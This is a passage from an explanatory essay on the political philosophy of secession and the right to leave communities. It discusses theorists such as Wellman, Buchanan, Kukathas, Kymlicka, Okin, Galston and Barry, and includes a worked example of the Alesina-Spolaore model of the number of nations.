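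Their most extreme case is a hermit in the woods. She has finished her education, has food and water, and may refuse medical treatment as any competent adult may. As the only member of her state, she can therefore protect the rights of everyone in it. If she may secede, Altman and Wellman have in effect adopted the view, which they reject, that a state has authority only over people who consent to it.

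This is a good argument against disqualifying a state for being small, but it depends on who lives there. A hermit can give up her own medical care, but parents cannot give up their children's schooling, so a settlement of twelve families would have to provide it. Angell and Huseby extend the hermit's case only to groups of educated adults, which would last only if new adults joined from outside. They also assume that the hermit owns her land and set aside the question of how anyone gains the right to remove land from a state's jurisdiction.

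Wellman's requirement that the remaining state still function would also stop the departures eventually. One hermit's departure would not affect a country of five million people, but the four-millionth departure might well leave it unable to function. A person's right to leave would then depend, arbitrarily, on how many others had already left.

Angell and Huseby welcome most of these consequences, because more people would live under arrangements they had chosen and some of the experiments might be useful to others. But they want a stricter rule about money, under which anyone who secedes must leave the remaining citizens with as many resources per head as the new state will have. This answers the complaint that Wellman would let a rich region abandon its poor neighbours. Wellman's own answer compares secession to divorce, where a rich spouse may leave a poor one but must go on paying. The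 Stanford article objects that nothing could make an independent state keep paying in the way that courts can enforce a divorce settlement.

### A remedy for injustice

Allen Buchanan, the leading remedial theorist, recognises three injustices that can justify unilateral secession: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of an agreement to let a group govern itself. On his view, a reasonably just state has legitimate authority over everyone in its territory, including people who would rather leave. A new state that governs decently therefore has a principled reason to refuse secession to one of its own districts. The theory sets no minimum size for a seceding group, but secession must be a last resort, and asylum would usually protect a single persecuted person well enough.

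Margaret Moore has objected that remedial theory has little to offer most independence movements, since nationalism usually drives them more than injustice does. Remedial theorists can answer that they restrict only unilateral secession and may still support generous self-government inside the state.

It is harder to say who should decide whether an injustice has occurred. Antić (2007), in *Procedure for Secession*, discusses Wayne Norman's point that secessionists and unionists are likely to disagree about which events count as injustices, and uses Yugoslavia as an example. Leading Serbian scholars argued that Croatia and Slovenia exploited Serbia, while Croatian and Slovenian economists argued the reverse. At the start of the war, Croats, Bosnians and Serbs all said they faced extinction. If each new minority judges its own grievance, the remedial theory will do little to stop repeated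 secession.

Antić would instead allow secession when all the main parties agree to it or at least two-thirds of the territory's population supports it. Under the second rule, the region in the earlier example of 1,000 voters would have stayed in its old state, because only 60% wanted to leave. If it had left anyway, the district, where 80% wanted to change sides, and the village, where exactly two-thirds did, could still have done so. A high threshold therefore protects whatever border exists at the start and prevents later changes mainly in places where opinion is mixed.

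Constitutions can add other obstacles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposed a constitutional right to secede because a minority could threaten to use it whenever it was about to lose a vote. Buchanan replied that requiring supermajorities and waiting periods could make the threat less useful, and Ethiopia's constitution includes a right to secede with hurdles of this kind. These practical hurdles slow secession but don't show that a smaller group has a weaker claim to it.

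The Stanford article suggests that whether a group needs a grievance to secede should depend on how dangerous the secession would be. Requiring Norwegians to prove that Sweden had oppressed them would have been unreasonable, but requiring proof of serious injustice seems more sensible in Croatia, where violence was likely. This is persuasive in both cases, but it makes the remedial theory a much weaker barrier to repeated secession. A small district that could leave safely would need no grievance, and safe departures might become more common as institutions improved.

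### Nations and political peoples

Another approach is to restrict secession to nations. David Miller gives nations a strong claim to statehood, though not always a right. He thinks members of a nation have special duties to one another and need institutions to carry them out, and that richer citizens are more willing to share with people they regard as their own. Neither reason applies to an arbitrary district or a hermit, so the restriction is principled and stops the splitting well before it reaches single persons.

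Restricting the right to secede to nations may not stop the splitting where its supporters would like. Nearly every state contains more than one nation, and nations often claim the same land. Someone who treats language as a mark of nationhood would find it awkward to give Catalonia a state and refuse one to Aran, a part of Catalonia with its own language. The restriction also does nothing for dissenters who belong to the same nation as the people they disagree with.

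Moore looks instead for a political people, a group that shares a political identity, can govern a territory that it justly occupies, and has a history of cooperation. A minority created by a new border will usually lack that history, though a district that has long run its own affairs may have it. Anna Stilz, another theorist of territorial rights, holds that a state should reflect the shared will of its people as well as protect their basic rights. If a minority remains alienated from the state's institutions, that is a reason to change them, even if nobody has wronged the minority. She usually favours more self-government over secession, because a claim that isn't based on injustice seldom outweighs the value of stability and the risk of violence. She gives no such claim to groups whose aims conflict with basic justice, such as keeping slaves. She excludes these groups on principle, but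 her preference for staying inside the state depends more on circumstances, so secession might be justified in a peaceful case.

Daniel Philpott, who defends a right to self-determination based on individual autonomy, tries to do without a definition of a people. He thinks "we know one when it announces, campaigns, or takes up arms" for self-government. Luque (2020), in *The “Who”*, objects that this only brings back Jennings's problem, because Philpott has to assume that Catalans are a separate people before he can count their votes alone. Choice theorists could borrow something like Moore's test, but then who may leave would no longer depend on choice alone.

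### Existing borders

The arbitrators who turned the Yugoslav republics' internal borders into international ones relied on a legal doctrine called *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess". The new republics of Spanish America had used it in the nineteenth century, and in 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited from colonial rule. The doctrine appeals because neighbours have less to fight over if nobody has to draw a new line. It also stops the splitting at a definite point, since the districts inside a departing republic may not secede from it.

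The reason is practical. A line that an empire drew to make tax collection easier does not give people on one side a better claim to self-government than people on the other. Borders also come in layers, from provinces down to communes, so the doctrine needs a further reason to choose one layer over another. Kosovo shows how much can depend on that choice. It was a province of Serbia with nearly the same powers as a Yugoslav republic until Serbia reduced them in 1989. European governments invited the republics to apply for recognition in 1991, but the invitation did not cover Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and Serbia still does not recognise it.

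If internal borders can become international ones, central governments have a motive not to create them. Buchanan raises this objection to plebiscitary rights in general, fearing that states would refuse to decentralise. Antić thinks the opposite effect is more likely, because nations will join a federation more readily if they know they can leave. His example is the withdrawal clause in the proposed European Union constitution, which he thought essential to ratification. French and Dutch voters had rejected the constitution in 2005, but the clause survived in the Lisbon Treaty, and the United Kingdom later used it to leave.

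### Self-government inside the state

A region can run its own schools and collect its own taxes without becoming a state. Bolzano, a mainly German-speaking province of Italy, had serious separatist disturbances in the 1960s. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) describes a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria that promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. Spolaore treats the treaty as a way to make that promise credible. A government can offer a region good terms to stay and then withdraw them once secession has become harder. An outside guarantor, which Kosovo lacked when it lost its autonomy in 1989, makes that more difficult.

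Autonomy still leaves some people outvoted. About a quarter of the province of Bolzano's residents speak Italian as their first language, so they are a local minority despite belonging to the national majority. As in Jura, these Italian speakers kept their citizenship and the protection of the national courts. Autonomy also makes further division less dangerous, because a town can gain control of its schools without acquiring an army.

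A principled argument for stopping at autonomy is that independence can give a group more than its complaint supports. If the complaint is about schools and language, control over both answers it. The argument fails against people who want independence for its own sake, and Wellman thinks they should be allowed to secede if both the new state and the remaining one can function.

Governments can also pay a region to stay. Spolaore distinguishes payments to regions that dislike the central government's policies from payments to poor regions. In theory, the first kind can hold a country together whenever its break-up would do more harm than good, because the people who benefit from unity could compensate those who do not. In practice, a region's dislike of central policies is hard to measure, and the region has an incentive to exaggerate it. The payments may also go from poor taxpayers to a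 rich region. Payments to poor regions are easier to arrange, but they give rich regions another reason to leave.

### The right to ignore the state

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought nothing should stop the splitting. In a chapter of *Social Statics* (1851) called "The Right to Ignore the State", he started from the principle that each person may do as he wishes provided he does not infringe anyone else's equal freedom. Spencer argued that someone who gives up the state's protection and stops paying for it infringes no one's freedom, but that forcing him to pay infringes his. He compared this person to a religious dissenter who refuses to support an established church, and thought that people who defended the dissenter's right to refuse should also defend the right to ignore the state.

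Spencer admitted that in a thoroughly immoral society the principle would produce anarchy, and he left the chapter out when he revised the book in 1892. His version is also narrower than secession, because earlier in the book he denied that anyone could justly own land privately. A person who ignored the state could therefore withhold taxes but had no land of his own to withdraw from it.

In *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, a review of Buchanan's 1991 book on secession, Tomasi defends an individual right to secede that does include land. Buchanan had argued that only groups can have a right to secede, because nobody can describe secession without mentioning a group. Tomasi replies that nobody can describe a marriage without mentioning a couple either, yet people can marry because each has an individual right to choose a spouse. In the same way, a thousand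 people with individual rights to secede could use them together.

Buchanan also joked about a world of "Everyman's yard his country". Tomasi expects that few people would fence off their yards, since they would lose the benefits of cooperation. For him, the right's main value is that it would make people who stayed responsible for choosing to belong. That is attractive, but if people stay mainly because they would lose too much by leaving, their staying is weaker evidence of consent.

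The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Antić quotes, objected that a general right to secede would make any coercive organisation illegitimate, because any group facing coercion could claim autonomy. Spencer would have accepted that conclusion as a description of a just society. A stronger objection to Spencer is that one person's withdrawal affects others. A man who stops paying for the police still benefits from their patrols of his street, and if he dams the stream, his neighbours need somebody with authority over both sides. These problems are smaller for a hermit than for someone in a block of flats.

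### How many states would voters choose?

Economists have asked where splitting would stop if it depended only on costs and votes. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore built the standard model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). They spread the world's population evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where she lives and what sort of government she wants. The model uses these quantities:

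- *N* is the number of countries, all of equal length.
- *k* is the cost of one government, whatever the size of its country.
- *g* is the value of government services to someone located at the capital.
- *a* measures how quickly that value falls with distance from the capital.

At distance *l* from her capital, a person gets services worth *g*(1 − *al*). More countries bring capitals closer to people, but each new government costs another *k*. If every capital is in the middle of its country, the average distance is 1/(4*N*). Counting the whole population as 1, the total cost of governments and distance is *Nk* + *ga*/(4*N*), which is lowest when

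*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*).

Voters would choose more countries than this. Suppose that the number can rise from *N* to *N* + 1 only with majority support in every country affected, and that everyone then pays an extra tax of *k*. The median voter's capital gets closer by 1/(2*N*(*N* + 1)), which is twice the average improvement. Voters therefore go on approving new countries until the number is close to

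*N* = √(*ga*/2*k*).

This is about 41% above the efficient number, because the majority votes for its own gain and ignores the loss to others. For example, the first split replaces one capital in the middle of the line with two, at a quarter and three-quarters of its length. The outer half of the population is then closer to a capital by 1/4 of the line's length, but people around the old capital are further away, so the average improvement is only 1/8.

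If *g* = 400, *a* = 1 and *k* = 1, the efficient number is √100, or 10, and the voting formula gives √200, or about 14.

| Countries | Cost of governments | Cost of distance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 | 7.1 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The fourteenth country is worth about 1.10 to the median voter and costs her 1 in tax, so the vote to create it passes. A fifteenth would be worth only 0.95 to her, so that vote fails.

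The limit here is entirely practical. If *k* fell to a quarter of its value, both numbers would double, and if government cost nothing, there would be no limit. Spolaore adds that free trade makes small countries more viable, because their firms can sell abroad, and that a lower risk of war reduces the advantage of a large army. Both therefore weaken the main obstacles to further splitting.

The finding that voters split too much is less secure than the finding that costs limit the splitting. An Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book points out that the first finding depends on dissatisfaction rising in proportion to distance. If people at the far edges were much more dissatisfied than this assumes, they might have good reason to separate but too few votes to do it, and there could be too few countries. *The number and size of nations revisited* (Radax, 2009) notes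 that the finding also assumes an evenly spread population that never moves.

The most important assumption for trapped minorities is that neighbours want similar things. If dissenters were scattered evenly, as in one version of the earlier example, a new border would help none of them and still cost *k*, so the efficient number of countries would be one.

### A cycle of departures

Splitting and regrouping may also go on forever. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla begin as a group of three, but each would rather be in any pair than stay in that group or be alone. Anna prefers Ben to Carla, Ben prefers Carla to Anna, and Carla prefers Anna to Ben.

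1. Anna and Ben leave together, and Carla is alone.
2. Carla invites Ben to join her. He prefers her to Anna, so he goes, and Anna is alone.
3. Anna invites Carla, who prefers her to Ben. Carla goes, and Ben is alone.
4. Ben invites Anna, who prefers him to Carla. Anna goes, and Carla is alone again, as she was after the first step.

If all three people start alone, any two of them would form a pair. There are only five ways to divide three people into groups, and none of them lasts.

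Economists call such situations hedonic when people care only about who is in their own group. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, studied when a stable division exists. Under one of their tests, individual stability, a division is stable if nobody would rather be alone or move by themselves to another group whose members do not object. Anna, Ben and Carla could pass this test by staying together if each preferred the group of three to being alone, because anyone who left would have nobody to join. Once they had split into a pair and a single person, however, the cycle would start again, since in each later step one person leaves the pair to join the single person, who welcomes the move. Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that individually stable divisions do exist in some cases, roughly when groups differ along one scale, such as their tax rate,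 and each person has a favourite point on it.

The example proves only that endless regrouping is possible. Countries contain millions of people, and few of them choose a state by ranking its other citizens one by one. Moving costs can also end the cycle. Suppose each person values being with a favourite partner at 3, being with the other partner at 2, and being alone or in the group of three at 0. If changing groups costs 1.5, Anna and Ben still leave at the first step, but Ben then refuses Carla's invitation because he would gain only 1. The splitting stops there, leaving Carla alone against her wishes. Requiring a partner's consent to leave would also end the cycle, but Ben would then have no right to leave Anna.

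## Is freedom to leave enough to justify a community's authority?

The limits on secession do little for a lone dissenter. She has no district that could secede with her, so she must live under the community's rules or leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that freedom to leave is her one basic right against the community, and that outsiders should let the community run its own affairs as long as she has that freedom. He argued this in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and at book length in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003).

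### Kukathas's argument

Kukathas starts from conscience. He argues that people are disposed to do what they believe is right, and that acting otherwise causes them anguish that some would rather die than bear. Many liberals start instead from autonomy, the ability to examine one's beliefs and choose among ways of life. Kukathas answers them with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, which Norton (2003) describes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. The fisherman knows little beyond his own district and may be unable to evaluate his religion, but he has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his faith. Kukathas suggests that he may be better off insulated from challenges to his beliefs than exposed to them.

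The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should force a person to live in a way that she cannot accept in good conscience.
2. People mostly live by their beliefs in the company of others who share them, so they must be free to form associations and run them by their own rules, including illiberal ones.
3. A group has no rights of its own. Its authority comes from the acquiescence of its members.
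4. Each member must therefore be free to end that authority over her by leaving.
5. As long as members have this freedom, outsiders have no right to interfere in how the community treats them.

The title of the 1992 article adapts that of an essay by the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one natural right, everyone's equal right to be free. Kukathas argues that cultures have no rights beyond those of the free individuals who belong to them. He also thinks that groups change too much, often for political reasons, to hold rights. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (1997), he gives the example of the Pueblo Indians, who speak several mutually unintelligible languages. After 1680 they did not unite again until 1920, to defeat a bill in Congress that threatened their land. If a government gives such a group rights, it ties the members' interests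 to the views of whoever dominates the group at the time.

Kukathas's theory therefore gives minorities no special help, but it leaves them considerable freedom to live as they choose. The Amish, for example, could keep their children out of school. The book's title comes from his image of a liberal society as a sea and its associations as islands. The society is liberal because people can move between the islands, even if life on many of them is illiberal.

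In the 1992 article, Kukathas sets some limits. According to Marlies Galenkamp's paper on how far liberal states should tolerate minority practices, he forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" and requires the wider society to be open to people who leave. He also says that immigrant groups cannot expect the wider society to enforce their norms on their members. Ten years later he admitted that his liberal order would leave many children at the mercy of their groups and that parents might still have their daughters' genitals cut, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on cruel treatment. Kukathas does not defend such practices but accepts them as a consequence of denying the state authority to decide what is morally right for everyone.

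### Does a high cost make a person unfree?

Kukathas holds that a member is free to leave a community however much she would lose by leaving. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, report his comparison with a job. An employer who raises a worker's pay to keep her makes it more expensive for her to resign, but does not wrong her or make her less free to resign.

The comparison does show that having a lot to lose by leaving is not enough to make someone unfree. But a person can come to have more to lose either because staying gets better or because leaving gets worse. Suppose a worker's job is worth 10 to her and the next-best job is worth 8, so she loses 2 by resigning. If her employer makes the job worth 14, she loses 6 by resigning, but she can still leave for a job worth 8. If the employer instead keeps her from learning a skill, so that her next-best job is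 worth only 4, she also loses 6 by resigning, but now she has a worse job to go to. Baccarini and Perhat object to communities that do something like this, whose own policies make a member's prospects outside miserable. Kukathas could answer that the worker without the skill is still free to resign, but his comparison no longer shows that her employer has done nothing wrong.

His argument is stronger when the hardship of leaving comes from other people's choices. If the nineteen-year-old left, her mother might never write to her again, which would be a terrible loss. But her mother is also free to choose her associates, and a law that required her to write would make her act against her conscience.

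### Why not let the state decide?

Kukathas also argues against intervention by drawing on the history of toleration, which early liberals defended as a way to live with religious conflict. People in a diverse society disagree about what justice is as well as how to achieve it, so a state that ranks ways of life by how just they are must impose one side's answer on the others. He adds that telling the losers the outcome is fair may only insult them. He also distrusts officials, because modern states have tended to standardise their populations to count and manage them more easily.

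Dudek (2010), in *There must be some way out of here…?*, counts Kukathas among the writers who expect contact with the wider society to wear away a minority's harsher practices without any intervention. But contact can also make communities stricter, as sometimes happens when they fear for their identity. Dudek suggests that forced marriage among British Muslims developed partly out of a fear that young women would marry outside the faith. Nobody can tell from theory alone which reaction is more common.

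Another objection is that the state is usually involved already. Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that colonial rule and continuing discrimination have helped make women in minority communities vulnerable to mistreatment there. If a government has made it harder for these women to get welfare payments or legal aid, it does not become neutral by leaving the community alone. It could remove those barriers without judging anyone's way of life, so Kukathas's doubts about officials do not justify keeping the barriers.

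### Kymlicka's reply and Kukathas's answer

Will Kymlicka would give minorities more help than Kukathas would, but less authority over their members. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that cultures matter because they give people options and make those options meaningful. A minority can lose its culture when the majority outvotes it or outbids it for resources, so he supports external protections such as language rights and regional self-government. He rejects internal restrictions on members' basic liberties because protection meant to support members' choices should not help leaders stop them from questioning their culture.

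A single rule can both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. Kymlicka recognised that when an indigenous people holds its land in common to keep outsiders from buying it up, members cannot borrow against a plot of their own. He treats this restriction as a by-product of protecting the group, unlike a rule meant to suppress dissent.

He argues against Kukathas that groups can tolerate one another without allowing their own members any freedom. Under the Ottoman Empire's millet system, religious communities governed themselves, but their members had no right to change religion. Galenkamp quotes him as saying that Kukathas's model "does not recognize any principle of individual freedom of conscience". This is unfair as a general claim, because Kukathas would let a convert leave, but it is true for a member who wants to stay and disagree, since her conscience has no protection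 until she leaves.

Kymlicka would let governments force liberal principles on national minorities only to stop gross and systematic abuses, such as slavery. Otherwise, he wants the majority and the minority to negotiate. He says that national minorities have their own claim to self-government, and that liberal institutions tend not to last when outsiders impose them. He is more willing to enforce liberal principles on immigrant groups.

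Kukathas thinks Kymlicka's position is unstable. If "rejecting" internal restrictions only means disapproving of them, it does nothing for the people who live under them. If it means refusing to accept them, only practical difficulty could stop a government from intervening. Kukathas borrows Robert Goodin's distinction between excusing an act, which concedes that it is wrong but forgivable, and justifying it, which maintains that it is right. He argues that his own theory justifies leaving illiberal groups alone, while Kymlicka's can only excuse it.

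This argument is too hasty. A government may think a neighbouring country's law unjust and still believe, on principle, that it has no authority to overturn it. It can also act without force. Kukathas mentions giving sanctuary to dissenters, campaigning against a practice and withdrawing public money, and he grants that Kymlicka would accept many such measures. Sanctuary gives dissenters somewhere to sleep, which is more help than the majority's sympathy alone.

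Kukathas is more persuasive when he argues that it is difficult to treat groups like states. Kymlicka models relations between a majority and a national minority on treaties, but a treaty needs two parties, and members often dispute who speaks for the group. When some Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia questioned politically sensitive claims about their people's culture, the Aboriginal political leadership opposed them. A government that accepts one side as speaking for the Ngarrindjeri has already intervened in their affairs.

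He also points out that an internal restriction may be the only external protection a group has. Suppose each family would gain by sending its children to an outside school, but the community would dissolve if they all did. A rule against outside schools might hold it together. But leaving threatens the community too, so if its survival justifies the rule about schools, it might also justify forbidding members to leave. Kukathas has to say that a member's conscience outweighs the group's survival when she wants to leave but not when she wants to stay and break the rule. His best explanation is that the other members never agreed to associate with her on her terms. She could reply that she never agreed to theirs either, because she was born into the community.

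### Green on internal minorities

Green (1994) argues in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* that dissenters inside a minority have claims of the same kind as the minority. A minority asks for protection because a majority outnumbers it and controls institutions that shape its members' lives. Dissenters can say the same about the minority. They may be even more vulnerable, because they face both their own leaders and the outside majority. Anyone who accepts the minority's claim on these grounds therefore needs a reason to refuse the dissenters' claim.

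One possible reason is that a minority has far less power than a state, but it can still have great power over its own members. Another is that members can leave. Green answers that leaving a religion or a culture is so painful and disorienting that staying does not amount to consent, at least not in a sense that would cancel members' rights. He warns that a society on Kukathas's model could become "a mosaic of tyrannies: colourful, perhaps, but hardly free", as Galenkamp quotes him. Kukathas quotes the phrase in his book and defends his theory against it.

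As an argument for equal treatment, Green's point works best against people who claim special rights for groups. Kukathas claims no such rights, but his theory has a similar problem. Suppose a liberal state orders a community to keep its children in school until they are eighteen, and the elders object on grounds of conscience. The state could reply that they are free to emigrate. If freedom to leave justifies the community's authority over its members, it should also justify the state's authority over the community. Kukathas could answer that emigrants need another country to admit them, which fits his requirement that people who leave a group must have a society open to them. But he could not object that emigrating is a greater hardship than moving to the next town, because he denies that hardship makes people less free to leave.

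When dissenters and the majority conflict on matters of conscience, Kukathas would separate the two groups. He admits that no fundamental right can settle the terms of separation, since the two sides disagree about what is fundamentally right. In practice the dissenter usually moves and the community keeps the land, as the majority would have wanted. If three hundred dissenters asked for part of the land instead, his theory would not determine whether they should get it.

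### When the illiberal group wants a state

The stakes are higher when the group seeks independence. Webb argues that whether liberals can refuse an illiberal group the right to secede depends on what justifies that right. If self-determination matters for its own sake, illiberal groups have a claim to it too. If it matters because it serves individual autonomy and equality, a group will generally have no right to leave a state that already upholds both. Webb concludes that liberals must either limit the right to groups trapped in illiberal states or accept that it includes founding a state where citizens have unequal rights and are guaranteed only the right to leave.

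Wellman tries to avoid illiberal results by allowing secession only if the new state would be no less just or democratic. Webb says that restricting secession to liberal groups would exclude peoples such as the Tamils of Sri Lanka, the Kurds and the Acehnese, who he thinks place little value on individual choice. That is a crude description of millions of people who disagree among themselves, but he is probably right that few independence movements would pass a strict test.

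Accepting illiberal states would extend Kukathas's archipelago from communities to countries, where a right to leave is worth less. A woman who leaves an illiberal community inside a liberal state is already a citizen of that state. She can call its police and move to the next town without a visa. If the community becomes a state, she needs another state to admit her, and Kymlicka observes that most liberal theorists think states may refuse people entry. A liberal can therefore tolerate an illiberal community and still oppose its independence. Anyone who argues that exit makes illiberal states acceptable should also say who must admit the people who leave.

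### If "free to leave" means only "not prevented"

Kukathas requires very little more than a formal right to leave. He imagines Fatima, a Muslim wife and mother in a village, who believes that her religion and her family duties should govern her life and has no wish to live differently. He calls her free because she has not rejected this life and nobody would stop her from leaving. He says she is free even if she does not know that leaving is possible.

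Baccarini and Perhat respond with the case of Meliha, who also lives in a closed community but is deeply unhappy there and thinks its treatment of women is outrageous. She stays only because she does not know that women live differently elsewhere. Nobody prevents her from leaving, yet she lives in a way she cannot accept in good conscience, which is what Kukathas's theory was supposed to prevent.

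Much of his argument holds despite the example. It may still be true that people are free to form communities with illiberal rules and that groups have no rights of their own, whatever exit requires. A formal right to leave also matters in itself, because it forbids a community from forcing back people who leave. If an adult joined a monastery knowing what she was giving up, outsiders have good reason to leave her and the monastery alone.

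The argument fails where it treats staying as acquiescence. Kukathas wrote in 1992 that if a person stays in a community that outsiders consider unjust, although she is free to leave, "our concern about the injustice diminishes". That is reasonable if she knows what else she could do. Meliha does not know, so her staying is not evidence that she acquiesces. If a community's authority comes from its members' acquiescence, as Kukathas holds, Meliha's community has no authority over her.

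Kukathas answers that the other members have consciences too. They may sincerely believe that learning about other ways of life corrupts people, and he thinks that respect for freedom of conscience must extend to those who reject it as a value. Baccarini and Perhat reply that such people are asking to decide how others live rather than to live by their own consciences. Kukathas uses the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could hear the sirens' song and still get home, to show that a man can follow his conscience by giving up his autonomy. Baccarini and Perhat point out that Odysseus also blocked his sailors' ears, though some of them might have preferred to hear the song.

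Children are an even harder problem for Kukathas, because a six-year-old cannot leave, however much she knows. Norton agrees with him that a liberal society should tolerate associations that discriminate by sex or religion and restrict what their members say. But Norton wants exit to be a real option, which in a modern Western country means at least that everyone gets an education and that people who leave can find some way to support themselves. Where parents fall below minimal standards of care, such as by refusing a child medical treatment, the state should be able to "exit the child". Susan Moller Okin would ask for considerably more, but even Norton's modest conditions would require a community to do more than let people leave.

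## What does a person need in order to be able to leave?

Norton's conditions for a real option to leave are modest, but many women in illiberal communities do not have even those. This is the basis of the best-known argument against relying on a formal right of exit, which Susan Moller Okin made in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She thought the right was important but argued that women are usually less able to use it than men because of how their communities handle upbringing, education and marriage. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) had already agreed with her that tolerating such communities is in tension with feminism, but they disagreed about what outsiders should do.

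### Okin's argument

Okin starts with schooling. Parents who expect a daughter to spend her life as a wife and mother have little reason to pay for a long education, and some fear that it would make her unfit for that role. Nearly two-thirds of the world's adults who cannot read are women. A girl who leaves school early learns less about how other people live and will find it harder to earn a living among them. In many Hasidic Jewish communities, however, boys spend most of the school day on religious texts and girls get more secular teaching, so there the argument applies mainly to men.

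Marriage can make leaving harder. UNICEF estimates that about one in five young women worldwide married before eighteen, compared with about one in thirty young men. A girl who marries at sixteen usually stops studying, and by twenty she may have two children. If she leaves, she must either support them alone or give them up to her husband's family. An arranged marriage is not always forced, but a girl who refuses her parents' choice may lose their support before she has any other. Divorce rules can also be unequal. Under traditional Jewish law, a divorce requires the husband to give his wife a document called a *get*, so a husband who refuses can stop a devout woman from remarrying, even after a civil divorce.

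The last part of the argument concerns upbringing. A girl may never consider leaving if she has learned since childhood that women should defer to men, that her wishes matter less than her brothers', and that a woman alone outside the community will come to harm. Okin thought that leaving is close to unthinkable for many women. She added that they often want to stay and be treated fairly.

Okin concluded that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to do it. This is because the same treatment causes both. Taking a girl out of school at twelve wrongs her and also deprives her of what she would need to get away. Some people do have both a strong reason to leave and the means to do so, as a well-educated gay man may. But where mistreatment also makes leaving harder, a community will tend to keep the members it treats worse, and an outsider who judges it by how few people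 leave will think it better than it is.

The first two parts are fairly easy to check, since anyone can find out when girls leave school and when they marry. Upbringing is harder to judge from outside. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear a headscarf to school. They wanted to reassure their parents that the school would not corrupt them, and to show white boys how they expected to be treated. Many French feminists saw only subordination. Parekh also doubts that anyone can measure inequality between the sexes beyond a certain point, and he thinks it would be dangerous to make minorities reform before they receive any rights. His example shows that outsiders can misread a woman's obedience, but it doesn't address the situation of a girl who left school at twelve.

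### Galston's four conditions

The political philosopher William Galston wants the state to tolerate a wide range of communities, including many that do not value independent thought. He is a value pluralist: he thinks there are many real goods and no single scale on which to rank them. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* explains that such pluralists are reluctant to give any one value, including autonomy, special status. In a published lecture, Galston (2004) argued that individual rights alone cannot explain all the limits people want to put on government, such as limits on its power to intervene in religious institutions.

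Even so, he requires much more than an unlocked door. In his book *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he lists four conditions for a meaningful right of exit:

- **Knowledge:** the person is aware of alternatives to the life she is living.
- **Capacity:** she is able to assess those alternatives if she comes to want to.
- **Psychological freedom:** nobody has brainwashed her or put her under similar pressure that falls short of physical force.
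- **Fitness:** she could take part effectively in at least some other ways of life.

The nineteen-year-old in the farming community meets most of Galston's conditions. She knows that there are doctors, she has thought about the rule on schooling and rejected it, and she evidently thinks for herself. She fails the fitness condition because she has no school certificate. Suppose she has an eighteen-year-old sister who also left school at fourteen and has never wanted to do anything but farm. The sister is just as unfit for life elsewhere, but nobody will notice unless she changes her mind. The conditions still apply to her, because they concern what she could do if she came to want a different life.

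Okin criticised Galston as well as Kukathas. She thought that applying his conditions seriously to girls would require far more intervention than he seemed to expect. This is a fair criticism of how he uses the conditions, but hardly an objection to the conditions themselves, which cover much of what she says women lack. The main difference is that Galston's psychological condition is aimed at something like a cult, while Okin was worried about ordinary upbringing in communities where nobody is trying to break anyone's will.

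### Barry's three kinds of cost

Someone who meets all four conditions may still find the costs of leaving too high. According to *Religious Exit Costs* (2025), most research on people who leave religions covers who they are, why they left and how they fare afterwards, and there is little systematic theory about the costs of leaving. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry proposed a simple classification of these costs by source.

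Intrinsic costs are an inherent part of leaving. A Catholic who leaves the Church can no longer receive its sacraments, and no government could restore them. Associative costs arise when other people freely choose their company, as when her old friends from the parish stop inviting her to dinner. A government could in theory punish them for this, but Barry thinks a liberal one must not. External costs are losses that the group and its members have no right to impose, as when an employer who belongs to the same church sacks her for leaving it. Barry thinks the state may reduce only external costs. It can forbid such dismissals or make the employer compensate her.

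In a chapter reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike 2003), Barry argues that a group may require its members to accept unequal rules as a condition of belonging, but may not inflict "gratuitous losses" on those who leave or whom it expels. He complains that people who praise the right of exit seldom insist that members be able to use it in practice. He compares them to the princes who made the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, which let each ruler choose his territory's religion and gave subjects who could not accept it a right to emigrate. But emigrants first had to pay off their debts to the prince, and some could never afford to.

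Associative and external costs are hard to tell apart in a small place. Suppose a baker leaves a church to which all her customers belong. The cost looks associative if each customer decides separately to stop buying from her, and external if the elders order a boycott. She goes bankrupt either way, and a court would have trouble finding out which had happened.

Barry sorts the costs of leaving by who is entitled to impose them, regardless of their size. The nineteen-year-old might get over losing her wages in a year and never get over losing her mother, yet under his rule the state may address only the wages. The rule is sensible for deciding what to forbid. It is less helpful for deciding whether a member who stays accepts how the community treats her, because a woman who stays only to keep her mother may accept very little of it.

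Barry would also resist the last part of Okin's argument, since he denies that religion or culture can take an opportunity away. If wind and tide allow a ship to leave harbour, the crew has an opportunity to sail, even if a bad omen persuades them to stay. Likewise, a member of a sect that forbids every book but the Bible has the same opportunity to read other books as anyone else, provided she can read and has access to a public library. On this view, a woman who stays because her faith rules out leaving has passed up a real opportunity. But someone must have taught the sect member to read, so even Barry's account of opportunity depends on the schooling that Okin found unequal.

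### Is leaving a group easier than leaving a country?

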